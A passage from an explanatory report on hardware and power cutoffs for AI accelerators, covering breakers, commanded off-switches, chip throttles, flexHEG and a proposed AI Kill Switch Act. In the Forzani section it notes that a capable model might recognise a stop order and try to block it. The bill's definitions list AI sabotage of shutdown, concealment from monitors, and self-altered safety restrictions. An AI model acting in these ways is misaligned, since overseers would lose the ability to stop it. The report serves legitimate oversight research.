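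Smoothing the swings can change this calculation. Meta fills the pauses with dummy arithmetic that can draw nearly 800 watts per accelerator, and reports that this slows training by less than 3 per cent. The dummy arithmetic steadies the load on the grid, but it also raises the average current and heats the breaker more. Capacitors can smooth the load without wasting power this way, though they smooth the current through the breaker only if they are on the rack's side of it.

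### False trips in a large cluster

Weinmann describes the choice of trip curve as a compromise, because a breaker that reacts quickly protects equipment better but causes more nuisance trips. A rate that would be negligible in a house can be intolerable in a cluster. Suppose each device trips falsely once in 50 years, which is an assumption and not a measured rate. With one device on each of 100,000 accelerators, the cluster would have

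100,000 / (50 × 365) ≈ 5.5 false trips a day

or one every 4.4 hours. In synchronised training, every accelerator waits for the slowest, so losing one can stop the whole job until it restarts from a saved copy. If each restart cost half an hour, the cluster would lose about 11 per cent of its time. Operators who lost that much work would have a strong reason to bypass the devices.

To keep the cluster to one false trip a month, each device would have to average more than 8,000 years between false trips. Using fewer devices is easier. One for every 72 accelerators would mean about 1,400 devices and a false trip every 13 days, though each trip would cut off 72 accelerators instead of one.

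This arithmetic gives only an average, so it doesn't show how the trips would cluster. A cooling failure could warm every breaker in a hall at once, and a software update could raise every rack's power on the same afternoon. Breakers with thresholds close to the normal load might then open together.

### Opening only the nearest breaker

When one rack fails, its breaker should open and the upstream breaker should stay closed, which engineers call coordination. In Huntington and Tu's layout, 125-ampere branches draw from 1,250-ampere feeders, so a feeder can supply ten fully loaded branches, and an unnecessary feeder trip would cut off all of them.

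Coordination is simple for an overload in one rack. If one branch draws 250 amperes and nine others draw 100 each, the feeder carries 1,150 amperes, which is below its rating. The overloaded branch opens after 33 seconds and the other nine keep running.

A short circuit is harder, because the fault current passes through both breakers. Suppose the feeder breaker's magnetic element also acts at ten times its rating, or 12,500 amperes. A fault of 5,000 amperes would trigger the branch breaker's magnetic element but not the feeder's, and the branch breaker could clear it in about 20 milliseconds. A fault of 15,000 amperes would trigger both, and all ten racks would lose power. To avoid this, the specifier can delay the feeder breaker or use power converters that limit the fault current to a level between the two magnetic settings.

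A faster upstream device can upset this order. A solid-state breaker on the feeder could open in under a millisecond, long before a moulded-case breaker on the branch clears the fault. Huntington and Tu also allow for relays that shut down the source quickly on a high overcurrent, which could have the same effect. They list branch coordination among the engineering work still in progress.

Synchronised jobs can also overload every branch slightly at the same time. A main switchboard of the kind Meta uses may open after 60 seconds at 15 per cent over its limit, while the panels below it can carry that overload for longer. The switchboard would then disconnect a large part of the building before any panel opened. The switchboard could also be overloaded when no panel was, because the panels' combined ratings may exceed its own.

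Meta uses a program called Dimmer to lower accelerator power when a panel or switchboard reaches 97 per cent of its limit. Dimmer acts on a seven-second average, which is short enough for it to respond before the breakers trip. If a server loses contact with Dimmer, it returns to a preset safe power. The program prevents most trips, and the breakers still work if it fails.

### The specifier's choices

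The 125-ampere breaker is a sound choice for protecting the cable, with software such as Dimmer keeping the load below the breaker's threshold. A hard-wired cutoff is usually better than a bimetal for limiting computing because its threshold is more exact. A bimetal makes sense for that purpose mainly if the specifier distrusts all electronics and can accept a wide margin.

| Decision | Option | What speaks for it |
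|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Above the rack's maximum load | Few false trips; full protection for a cable of the right size |
| Threshold | Below the rack's normal load | Limits computing in the rack, though often by less than the cut in power |
| Delay | Seconds to minutes, with a bimetal | Ignores every permitted peak and contains no electronics |
| Delay | Milliseconds, with a hard-wired sensor | Catches bursts and limits damage from faults; needs a delay longer than the permitted peaks |
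| Temperature | Uncompensated bimetal | Simpler, and trips earlier when the cable is also in warm air |
| Temperature | Compensated bimetal | Keeps a power ceiling steadier and makes it harder to raise by cooling the breaker |
| Number of devices | One per accelerator | Disconnects only the accelerator at fault |
| Number of devices | One per rack | Far fewer false trips, and accelerators can share the power allowance |

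## Placing the cutoff, protecting it and proving that it works

After choosing a threshold, a specifier still has to decide where the cutoff goes, who may touch it and how often to test it. That work is worthwhile only if a separate physical layer adds something to well-made software. A radiotherapy machine from the 1980s provides some of the clearest evidence that it can.

### The same fault with and without an interlock

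Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) designed the Therac-25 to treat tumours with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, killing some patients and seriously injuring others. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) compares it with an earlier model, the Therac-20, which had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL chose not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

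According to the engineering magazine Create, one of the software errors could leave the Therac-25's turntable in the wrong position if the operator switched from X-rays to electrons within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting itself up. The Therac-20's software contained the same error, but there it only blew a fuse in the interlock, and nobody recognised it until after the Therac-25 accidents.

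The interlock worked even though its designers didn't know about the error, because it responded to the physical state of the machine. But it also hid the error, and AECL reused some of the older software in the new machine. Anyone who fits a backup should therefore investigate each time it acts. Many breakers accept an auxiliary contact that signals whether the breaker is open, without allowing remote operation.

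Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on software alone. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure. When a clinic reported a possible overdose, the company replied that one was impossible. The lack of a hardware interlock was one of several causes, but adding one would have protected patients despite the others.

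After a recall in 1987, the Therac-25 gained hardware safeguards against software errors. Leveson's later article *The Therac-25* adds that software often controls the hardware backups that still exist today.

### An attack on a programmable safety system

The Therac-25 accidents involved no attacker, but in 2017 intruders used malware known as Triton to attack the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how they moved through the plant's networks to its safety controllers and altered the firmware in the controllers' memory. The malware could give them complete remote control of the system that was supposed to shut the plant down in an emergency.

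The plant survived because bugs in the malware led several controllers to detect an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state. The investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion, and the manufacturer fixed the vulnerability in 2018. The attack shows that a capable intruder can get past the separation that programmable safety systems depend on, though one attack on one model doesn't show that such systems are generally unsound.

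Idaho National Laboratory, which advises American industry on such attacks, recommends physical limits that hold even if an intruder controls the software. *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* (Lampe and Gold, 2025) describes three ways to build them. An engineer can replace digital logic with a physical mechanism, run the two in parallel, or add a physical boundary beyond the limit the software enforces. Meta's breakers already provide such a boundary, because they open if the Dimmer program fails to keep a panel's load down.

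Idaho National Laboratory calls these measures "engineered controls", but a buyer should not assume that the term means software-free. The laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)* includes controls that act through algorithms as well as physical ones. Lampe and Gold also acknowledge that engineered controls are hard to scale because engineers often design them for one specific situation.

### A passive shutdown device for reactors

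Nuclear engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades. Japanese engineers are developing a device for sodium-cooled reactors in which an electromagnet holds a control rod above the core. Part of the magnet is an alloy that loses its magnetism at about 660 °C (Yamasaki, 2024). If the coolant overheats, the magnet releases the rod and gravity drops it into the core, which stops the chain reaction.

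The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) two main requirements for passive shutdown systems are that they need no intelligent sensing or control system and that they fail in a safe condition. The Japanese device also releases its rod if the magnet loses power. A thermal breaker fails less safely, because if its latch jams, it stays closed and gives no sign of the fault.

The Japanese programme has tested several properties separately. Engineers studied the device's basic characteristics outside a reactor, and irradiation tests on its components found no harmful effect. In the experimental reactor Joyo, they tested whether the magnet would hold the rod steadily under operating conditions, and whether the drive could reconnect to the rod and lift it out again. The Joyo tests are therefore better evidence about false trips and resetting than about release in an accident.

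The placement of thermal cutoffs still needs work. JAEA's *Developing a Self-Actuated Shutdown System (SASS) for Sodium-Cooled Fast Reactors* (2025) reports laboratory measurements of the flow around the magnet, including a region of slow flow near the collector, which guides hot coolant towards the alloy. The alloy can respond only to coolant that reaches it. A bimetal on an accelerator's cooling plate is likewise limited to the heat that reaches it, so its designer would have to measure how quickly heat arrives from each vulnerable part.

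### From the chip to the hall

A cutoff close to the chip disconnects little else. Placing cutoffs closer to the building's supply requires fewer of them, but each one stops more work when it opens. The energy stored downstream of a cutoff determines how long the load can keep running after it opens. The times below are rough estimates at full load.

| Position | What it isolates | What else stops | Energy stored downstream |
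|---|---|---|---|
| Die | The circuits on one chip | Any job that needs that chip | Tiny capacitors; microseconds |
| Module | One accelerator, with its memory and power circuits | Any job that needs that accelerator | Capacitors; milliseconds |
| Board | Often eight accelerators | Other components on the same supply | Larger capacitors; milliseconds |
| Rack feed, DC side | Up to 72 accelerators, if every feed opens | All other equipment in the rack | Capacitors in the power shelves; a fraction of a second |
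| Rack feed, AC side | The same rack and its power converters | Any neighbouring rack that shares the converters | Batteries, if fitted; a minute or more |
| Hall feed | Hundreds of accelerators or more | Everything on the feed | Depends on where the batteries are |

The capacitor times follow from the stored energy, ½CV², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. For example, a module with 5 millifarads at 54 volts stores about 7 joules, which it would use up in 7 milliseconds at 1,000 watts.

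Only the chipmaker can put a cutoff on the die, and an inspector can't check it by eye. On-chip security circuits could enforce a command, but they also have to resist physical tampering. A bimetal disc fits on a module or board, but a large cluster would need tens of thousands of them. An ordinary breaker fits on the rack feed, where an electrician can see, test and replace it.

Placing the cutoff on a hall feed is less selective. Huntington and Tu plan power blocks of 4.8 megawatts, each of which could supply about 14 racks at 330 kilowatts per rack, or roughly a thousand accelerators. They expect the first 800-volt feeds to serve only the GPU racks. An engineer could then cut those feeds while cooling pumps on the AC supply kept removing the remaining heat.

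### Why an open feed may not stop the load

NVIDIA's power rack stands beside the compute racks and converts the building's AC supply to 800 volts DC. One version contains four 20-kilowatt battery units, which together can supply 80 kilowatts for 60 seconds. The batteries and converters connect to the same 125-ampere cable to the compute rack. If a breaker on the AC side opens, the batteries can keep an 80-kilowatt load running for another minute. A breaker on the DC cable disconnects the load from both the grid and the batteries.

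The batteries hold at least 80 kilowatts × 60 seconds, or 4.8 megajoules. If they can deliver the same energy more slowly, a load throttled to 20 kilowatts would run for four minutes. This extra running time doesn't affect protection of the AC cable, where current stops at once, but it matters a great deal when the aim is to stop a dangerous computation. In one minute, a single 400-gigabit-per-second network link can carry 3 terabytes, enough for three copies of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter.

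Without batteries, the delay is much shorter. Each converter in the power rack stores 1,200 joules to smooth its load, enough for about 66 milliseconds at its full output of 18.3 kilowatts.

Spare feeds can also keep a rack running after a breaker opens. In NVIDIA's present AC design, a rack has four feeds and needs only three, so the designer of a cutoff has to link the breakers so that they all open together. The spare feed also raises the amount of power the breakers let through. If a rack is meant to be capped at 300 kilowatts but still draw that much after losing a feed, each breaker must pass 100 kilowatts, so the rack could draw 400 kilowatts with all four feeds working.

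Larger power systems have similar arrangements. Huntington and Tu describe one with a spare power block for every four and a fast switch that transfers the load to the spare if one of the four fails. A cutoff upstream of that switch would only transfer the load to the spare. To stop the load, the cutoff has to be downstream of every battery and every point where another supply, including a site generator, joins.

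Each 800-volt cable has a contactor that cuts the power if its interlock circuit breaks. A designer could add a bimetal thermostat to that circuit, so that an overheated cooling plate would disconnect the rack. This would not be strictly passive, because the contactor needs power to stay closed. But if plain wiring carries the interlock signal, the arrangement needs no trusted software, and a broken wire turns the rack off. A breaker should remain behind the contactor in case the contactor welds shut.

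### Programs, people and the right to reset

A program can affect a breaker's strip only by heating it, which brings the breaker closer to opening. If the threshold is below the rack's maximum load, anyone who can run a heavy enough job could trip the breaker on purpose. The 125-ampere breaker in the earlier example avoids this problem.

A person with access to the breaker can replace it, bridge it or reset it. Lampe and Gold prefer settings that someone has to change by hand on the device over ones that software can change, but they describe control of physical access as "not fool-proof". For safety controllers, the FBI recommends locked cabinets and regular audits of physical keys, and both measures apply directly to breakers. It also recommends an alarm whenever a controller's key switch is in the position that allows reprogramming.

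Numbered seals on the cabinet, the threshold dial and the wiring terminals don't prevent interference, but they make it visible at the next inspection. At the utilisation assumed earlier, ten thousand H100s need 29 days for 10²⁵ operations, so an operator who broke a seal just after a quarterly inspection could finish a run of that size before the next one. An inspector concerned with training runs should visit at intervals shorter than a run, or keep a separate record of the current in each feed. If the record shows a feed carrying more than its breaker's tripping current for hours, something is wrong with the breaker or the meter.

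At each visit, the inspector should compare the breaker's model, rating and dial position with the approved drawings, and check for unapproved accessories, such as a motor drive, which may let someone close the breaker remotely. Written rules about access are also useful, but Idaho National Laboratory rates policies and procedures as cheaper and less effective than engineered controls.

Who may reset the cutoff should depend on its purpose. If it protects a cable, the site's electrician can reset it after finding the cause, because the owner loses most from a fire. If it enforces a limit on the owner, someone else should hold the reset key. Trip-free construction doesn't restrict who can reset the breaker, because anyone standing at it can close it again once the strip has cooled.

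Relying on an outside key-holder need not leave much hardware idle. At one false trip every 13 days, the earlier cluster would lose less than 0.01 per cent of its rack time if each trip left a rack idle for a day. This assumes a spare rack is available, so the job can restart without waiting for the key-holder. A hall-feed cutoff would leave far more hardware idle during the same wait.

### How breakers fail to open

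A breaker can carry current for years after losing the ability to interrupt it. A severe fault can melt the surfaces of the contacts, which may then weld together as they cool or the next time they close, and the spring may be too weak to pull them apart. Grease in the latch can dry out and harden, especially in a breaker that nobody has operated for years. Corrosion or a cracked trip bar can also keep a breaker from opening. In all these cases the breaker still carries current, so the defect remains hidden until an overload occurs or someone tests the breaker.

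Some designs are defective from the start. Federal Pacific Electric sold its Stab-Lok breakers widely in North America from the 1950s to the 1980s. In tests of breakers taken from homes, including many by the engineer Jesse Aronstein, roughly a quarter or more of some types failed to open at overloads where the American standard requires them to. A New Jersey court later found that the company had knowingly sold breakers it had not tested to the standard named on their labels. A certification mark is therefore weaker evidence than a test on the batch the buyer receives.

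Results for breakers in general are better, but a widely quoted survey by NETA, an American association of electrical testing firms, still found that about a fifth of low-voltage breakers had a problem affecting their operation and about a tenth didn't operate at all. Those breakers varied in age and maintenance history, so the figures don't predict how a new breaker in a clean data hall would perform. But with failure rates this high, it is unreasonable to assume that an untested breaker works.

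### How often to test

If hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance that a working device has failed by a time t after its last test is 1 − e^(−λt). Averaged over the whole interval T between tests, the chance of finding it failed when an overload comes is

P = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, this is close to λT/2. The calculation assumes that every test finds every fault and that someone repairs each fault immediately.

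If one breaker in ten no longer works after ten years without a test, the failure rate is about 1 per cent a year. This roughly matches the NETA figure, assuming its breakers had also gone ten years without a test. The table applies the 1 per cent rate to the earlier cluster's 1,400 devices.

| Time between tests | Average chance of failure on demand | Breakers unable to open, out of 1,400 |
|---|---|---|
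| 1 month | 0.04% | Fewer than 1 |
| 1 year | 0.5% | 7 |
| 2 years | 1.0% | 14 |
| 5 years | 2.5% | 34 |
| 10 years | 4.8% | 68 |
| 25 years | 11.5% | 161 |

The IAEA derives a target for passive reactor shutdown from the goal for the whole shutdown function, which is a failure probability of less than one in a hundred million. It puts the failure probability of a reactor's main protection system at about one in a million, so the passive system can fail no more than once in a hundred demands. At the failure rate assumed here, a breaker tested every two years would meet that target.

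Multiplying the failure probabilities of firmware and a breaker gives the chance that both fail only if they fail independently. Suppose each fails once in a hundred demands. With independent random faults, both would fail about once in ten thousand demands. If an attacker has already disabled the firmware, only the breaker remains, and the chance of failure is one in a hundred. A safety case for an AI cutoff should state both figures.

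Testing every breaker once a year would mean testing about four a day, and each test disconnects a feed. On racks with a spare feed, technicians could test one feed at a time while the job continued. On other racks, they would have to fit the tests into planned maintenance.

A quick test may miss important faults. Pressing a breaker's test button usually exercises the latch and spring but not the bimetal. To check the bimetal, a technician disconnects the breaker, passes a known overload current through it and times the trip. If the annual button test finds 70 per cent of failures and a current test every ten years finds the rest, the average chance of failure on demand is about

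0.7 × 0.01 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 0.01 × 10/2 = 0.0185

or 1.9 per cent. That is better than the 4.8 per cent without the button test, but nearly four times the 0.5 per cent that a full annual test would achieve. Even the current test leaves one thing unproved, because test sets normally supply the current at low voltage and so don't show that the breaker can put out an arc at 800 volts. The evidence for that has to come from the manufacturer's tests on breakers of the same design.

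### When the test is dangerous or destructive

Testing a mechanical safety device can recreate the hazard it guards against. Power stations have long used mechanical trips to stop turbines that spin too fast, and the traditional test is to run the turbine too fast. EPRI cites insurance data suggesting that about half of recent turbine losses happened during such tests. EPRI prefers digital trips partly because engineers can test them without overspeeding the turbine, and partly because they have more accurate thresholds and automatic diagnostics.

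A cutoff for accelerators can avoid this problem if the designer plans for it. It should be possible to test the bimetal on the cooling plate without overheating an expensive chip. A small heater beside the bimetal could warm it, though software must not be able to switch the heater on. Alternatively, a technician could remove the bimetal and test it in an oven, then refit it and check that it makes good contact with the plate. The IAEA lists testing and resetting in place as desirable but not mandatory for passive shutdown systems.

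Tripping a one-shot device shows that it worked but also destroys it. A thermal fuse can't be used again once it has melted, and the same would be true of the dissolving wire in an energy budget. Measuring a fuse's resistance shows that it conducts, but not that it will open at the right temperature.

The buyer therefore has to test a sample and infer the quality of the rest. If n randomly chosen devices all work, the buyer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than 1 per cent of a large batch would fail, the buyer must destroy 299 devices without a failure, and to show fewer than 0.1 per cent, nearly 3,000. These results apply only to new devices. Years of heat and vibration may change how a fuse behaves, so the operator also needs to remove some from service at intervals, test them to destruction and replace them.

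## Adding an outside command when no physical signal is good enough

Heat and current measurements can't show what a computation is for, so a cutoff meant to stop a dangerous computation needs a decision from outside. Circuit breaker makers have long sold accessories for opening a breaker remotely. The two main ones, the shunt trip and the undervoltage release, respond to opposite signals, and designs for commanded cutoffs on AI chips fall into the same two groups.

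### Opening on a signal, or on the loss of one

A shunt trip is a small electromagnet beside the trip bar. When voltage is applied to its coil, a plunger pushes the bar, and the latch and spring open the contacts as in any other trip. In an undervoltage release, a spring pushes the plunger and the coil holds it back, so the breaker opens if the holding voltage disappears. IEC 60947-1, the general standard for industrial switchgear, requires the release to open the breaker when the voltage falls to between 70 and 35 per cent of its rated value. Below 35 per cent, the release must also prevent anyone from closing the breaker, so whoever supplies the voltage also controls whether the breaker can be reset.

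The choice between an undervoltage release and a shunt trip matters most when a control wire breaks. Suppose the wire to each of the earlier cluster's 1,400 racks breaks once every 100 years on average, or 14 breaks a year across the cluster. With undervoltage releases, 14 racks a year would lose power unnecessarily. Shunt trips would keep those racks running, but the outside command couldn't shut them down until someone found the break. If technicians tested every circuit once a year, about seven racks would be in that condition at any time. A supervision relay can detect most breaks immediately by passing a small current through the shunt trip's coil and raising an alarm if the current stops.

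A shared supply is a bigger worry for undervoltage releases, because if one supply powers all 1,400 and fails, every rack loses power at once. Installers can add a delay unit that keeps the coil energized through a brief voltage dip, or give each group of racks its own supply.

Neither accessory can check who is sending the signal. An operator could keep an undervoltage release energised with a battery, and an intruder who can apply a voltage to a shunt trip's wire can open the breaker. The AI designs use cryptography to deal with both problems.

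### Permission that runs out

Petrie's embedded off-switch is the chip-level equivalent of an undervoltage release. Petrie chose this approach because nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Such a chip would still run out of permission. The design puts thousands of small circuits called security blocks on each accelerator, and every block goes through the same steps:

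1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one use only, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce with a private key.
4. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which is built into its wiring, and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

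That part can do something very simple, such as send data left or right according to its address, as long as calculations fail without it. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Replaying an old licence doesn't work, because it matches a different nonce. Petrie puts the chance of a new nonce matching an old one at about 10⁻²⁵, even after a million chips have used licences for five years.

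Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add roughly 0.5 per cent to an H100's total. Ansari considers that budget tight once designers add protection against attackers who monitor the chip's power use and against glitches (brief disturbances that make a circuit skip a check). But blocks five times as large would add only 2.5 per cent, so size alone is unlikely to rule the idea out.

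The blocks run no program. An ordinary microcontroller can carry the nonces and licences, because tampering with it could stop a licence from arriving but couldn't forge one. As with the keep-alive signal described earlier, the trusted software is at the sending end, where the licences are signed. Petrie's example assumes a thousand blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day, which comes to about 23,000 signatures a second. At that rate a computer would have to apply the policy, though people could set it.

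Refusing a licence also doesn't stop the chip at once, because the chip can first use up its remaining allowance. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down honest users. With three-day licences, the training run on 100,000 H100s described earlier could finish on permission granted just before the authoriser decided to refuse further licences. The allowance counts operations, not hours, so it would last four times as long on a chip running at a quarter of its full speed.

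Petrie considers several physical attacks. A focused ion beam can rewire a circuit, but most such tools are too coarse for the smallest features on modern chips, and the attacker would need to make thousands of precise edits per chip. A backdoor added during design or manufacture could defeat every block at once. To detect one, Petrie proposes auditing the design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips. The scheme is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so unlocking a handful in a laboratory would not defeat it.

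Some blocks could use different methods in case the main one has a flaw. One variant uses no cryptography and holds 10,000 secret bits. Each licence must reveal 50 of them, which the block chooses at random. After a hundred licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the secret and would need about 33 million guesses to forge the next licence. At one guess a second, that would take roughly a year.

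### Orders to stop and orders to slow down

Forzani's kill switch, an undergraduate thesis project at Princeton, works like a shunt trip that checks the sender's identity. A monitor outside the GPU sends a 64-byte encrypted message. A circuit on the GPU inspects data on its way to memory, at a point hidden from both the operating system and the running model. When the message arrives, the circuit checks it against a secret key stored on the chip and a counter that rejects old messages. If both checks succeed, the circuit disables or slows the computation.

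Forzani built the circuit in a hardware description language for two small GPU designs and confirmed that it accepted genuine messages and rejected replayed ones. Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, roughly a microsecond at 1.4 gigahertz. The added circuitry would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

Getting the message to the chip is harder, because anyone who controls the route could drop it, which would have the same effect as cutting a shunt trip's wire. Forzani tried to disguise the message as ordinary sentences whose meanings encode the bytes, so that only a language model could decode it. But statistical analysis could pick out the sentences, and the decoding step looked different from normal inference, so a capable model might recognise a stop order and try to block it.

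Ma and Forzani argue that a valid order should shut the chip down completely only if the threat is certain and severe, because a full shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip. Their throttle, published in July 2026, instead restricts the chip's memory system by a chosen amount, so an authority that is unsure can start with a small restriction.

They tested the idea on a simulated A100, using the main calculations from three language models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. Inference has two phases. The model first reads the prompt, which involves a lot of arithmetic on data it can reuse, and then writes its answer one piece at a time, mostly waiting for memory. The most effective control was different in each phase:

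- Cutting the L2 cache (a store on the chip that all its cores share) to an eighth of its size reduced reading speed by up to 80 per cent, but barely affected writing.
- Making that cache eight times slower to respond reduced writing speed by 80 per cent, but barely affected reading.

An 80 per cent cut makes the affected phase take five times as long. If reading takes up a fifth of a request's time, cutting only the cache size would reduce overall speed by about 44 per cent, so a strong throttle needs both controls.

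Of the other two controls that Ma and Forzani selected, one limits the cache's bandwidth and the second limits access to each core's own shared memory. The second began in another Princeton thesis, *The AI Kill Switch*, in which Malek (2026) found that closing some banks of that memory effectively limited performance. All four controls adapt methods that chip designers already use, and need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. The chip settles at its new speed within 80,000 cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond.

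These results are for inference on a simulated older accelerator, so they don't establish how much the throttle would slow training. A throttled job also keeps running, which gives investigators more time but isn't enough when the job must be stopped.

### A processor that enforces rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious design called flexHEG. A second chip, the guarantee processor, sits between the accelerator and everything else and can inspect all the data and instructions that pass. Both chips sit in a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor's firmware can enforce rules, such as requiring a current licence for any computation above a certain size.

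A guarantee processor could therefore do things that a metal strip can't, such as count operations across many chips or block further training of a model that had failed a safety test. The chip's owner, a government or a group of governments could hold the power to change the rules. But the guarantee processor is also a firmware cutoff, and its firmware has to interpret complicated workloads correctly.

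The proposal also suggests that the processor should block the accelerator unless it receives a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. This helps keep the rules current but is far too slow for an emergency, since the 10,000-accelerator run described earlier takes only 29 days. Those in charge could shorten the interval, but the change would not affect an offline chip until its existing interval expired.

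If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate mechanism wipes the chips' secrets and can permanently disable the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism independent of the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. They are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

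### What each design still has to trust

| Design | What makes it act | Trusted parts at the breaker or chip | Trusted parts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shunt trip | A voltage arrives | Coil, plunger and wire | Whoever can send the voltage |
| Undervoltage release | A voltage disappears | Coil, spring and wire | Whoever supplies the voltage |
| Embedded off-switch | Licensed operations run out | Verification circuits, nonce generators and chip layout | Private keys, the licensing computer, the people who set its policy and the chipmaker |
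| Forzani's kill switch | An authenticated order arrives | Verification circuit, secret key and counter | The monitor, its copy of the key and the route to the chip |
| Memory throttle | An order arrives through a trusted route | Throttling circuits and the circuit that checks the order | Whatever detects the danger, and whoever may send the order |
| FlexHEG | A rule forbids the work, or an update is overdue | Guarantee processor, its firmware and the enclosure | The people who set the rules, the keys that sign updates and the supply chain |

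Ma and Forzani suggest that a future chip might classify a model's behaviour by itself, but this depends on a better understanding of what goes on inside models. Until then, the Princeton designs can be no better than the outside monitor that triggers them.

None of the chip designs is ready to buy. Ansari rates proposals for controlling AI hardware on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that a working system exists, and "near-term" means that engineers could build one without new research. A proposal that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear route to construction. These are the ratings for the seven enforcement mechanisms:

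| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers denying access | Currently deployable |
| Limits on links between chips | Near-term if outside the chips; speculative if built into them |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling of chips | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
| Export controls | Currently deployable |
| Licences for large computations | Currently deployable as a reporting duty; requires R&D if hardware enforces them |
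| Control of chipmaking equipment and factories | Currently deployable for monitoring and equipment limits; near-term for a full system |

The deployable mechanisms all work through companies and officials. Ansari published the ratings in April 2026, before the throttling paper, but a simulation would probably not change them much, because nobody has yet put any of these circuits into a commercial accelerator. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would take another four years to become common. A specifier who needs a cutoff sooner will have to work with the power supply, the network or the cloud provider.

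### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* opposes building remote shutdown into GPUs. The company points out that its chips run in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar systems and city traffic controls, where a false or malicious shutdown could endanger people. It argues that good security depends on layers, so that no single weakness can bring down a system, and that a kill switch would add such a weakness and be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors, governments and industry worked to remove them. NVIDIA thinks it would be perverse for the law to require a new flaw, particularly in hardware that nobody can patch.

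The company's example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the chip's existence damaged users' confidence. The best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The chip is therefore better evidence that a compulsory control may not work than that outsiders can take it over.

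NVIDIA has a commercial reason to resist, since foreign customers may avoid chips that another government can switch off. It also sells Sentry, a software alternative. These interests don't make its objection wrong. If one stop order works on every chip, anyone who steals it could stop them all, and the damage could exceed that of many incidents the switch was meant to prevent.

How serious the objection is depends on whether the chip stops when ordered to or runs only with permission. If it stops on command, a thief with the key could shut chips down. Someone who stole the private key in Petrie's design could only authorise more computing, which would defeat the safeguard but leave hospitals running. To cause a mass shutdown, an attacker would have to destroy the keys or cut off the supply of licences, and honest users would have until their allowances ran out to restore the supply.

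Petrie's defences against such attacks include backup copies of the keys in different places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and alternative routes for licences, including satellite links and hand-carried storage. Signing a licence could also require several independent parties to cooperate. For example, if any three of five key-holders can sign and each holder's key has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of three or more being stolen that year is about one in 100,000. That assumes the thefts are independent, which they wouldn't be if all five holders used the same faulty equipment. This also creates a new risk, because an attacker who destroyed three keys would leave too few to sign anything.

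These measures meet part of the objection. Owners know about the licences from the start, so they are not the secret backdoors that NVIDIA condemns, and distributing the keys removes the most obvious single point of failure. But the public key is wired into the chip, so if thieves obtained enough of the private keys for one batch, nobody could replace the public key on those chips. The designers propose audits and a mixture of block designs to guard against a mistake in the verification circuit, but these don't fully solve the problem. FlexHEG firmware is easier to correct, but Ansari considers FlexHEG's guarantee processor a single point of failure.

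Ma and Forzani instead propose making a wrong command less harmful. Shrinking the cache slows a language model's reading but may leave other programs unaffected, and even a badly affected program keeps running. This helps with mistakes, but an air-traffic system running at a fifth of its speed might fail as dangerously as one that had been shut off.

Who holds the keys also raises a political objection. Countries that import chips may refuse to depend on a foreign government's permission, and a government could use the same power against critics or competitors. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from several states. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such a system in detail and therefore rates the politics of remote disablement as speculative.

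### Who may give the order

Petrie leaves the choice of authoriser to others, and legislators have begun to consider who that should be. The main U.S. proposal is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026). The details below come from the sponsor's text of 13 July, ten days before the bill was introduced.

The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The definition includes:

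- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, such as a system altering its own safety restrictions without authorisation.

The order could require the company to stop inference, cut off users or shut the system down. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to comply in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. A federal appeals court could also review the order. A company that defied it could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

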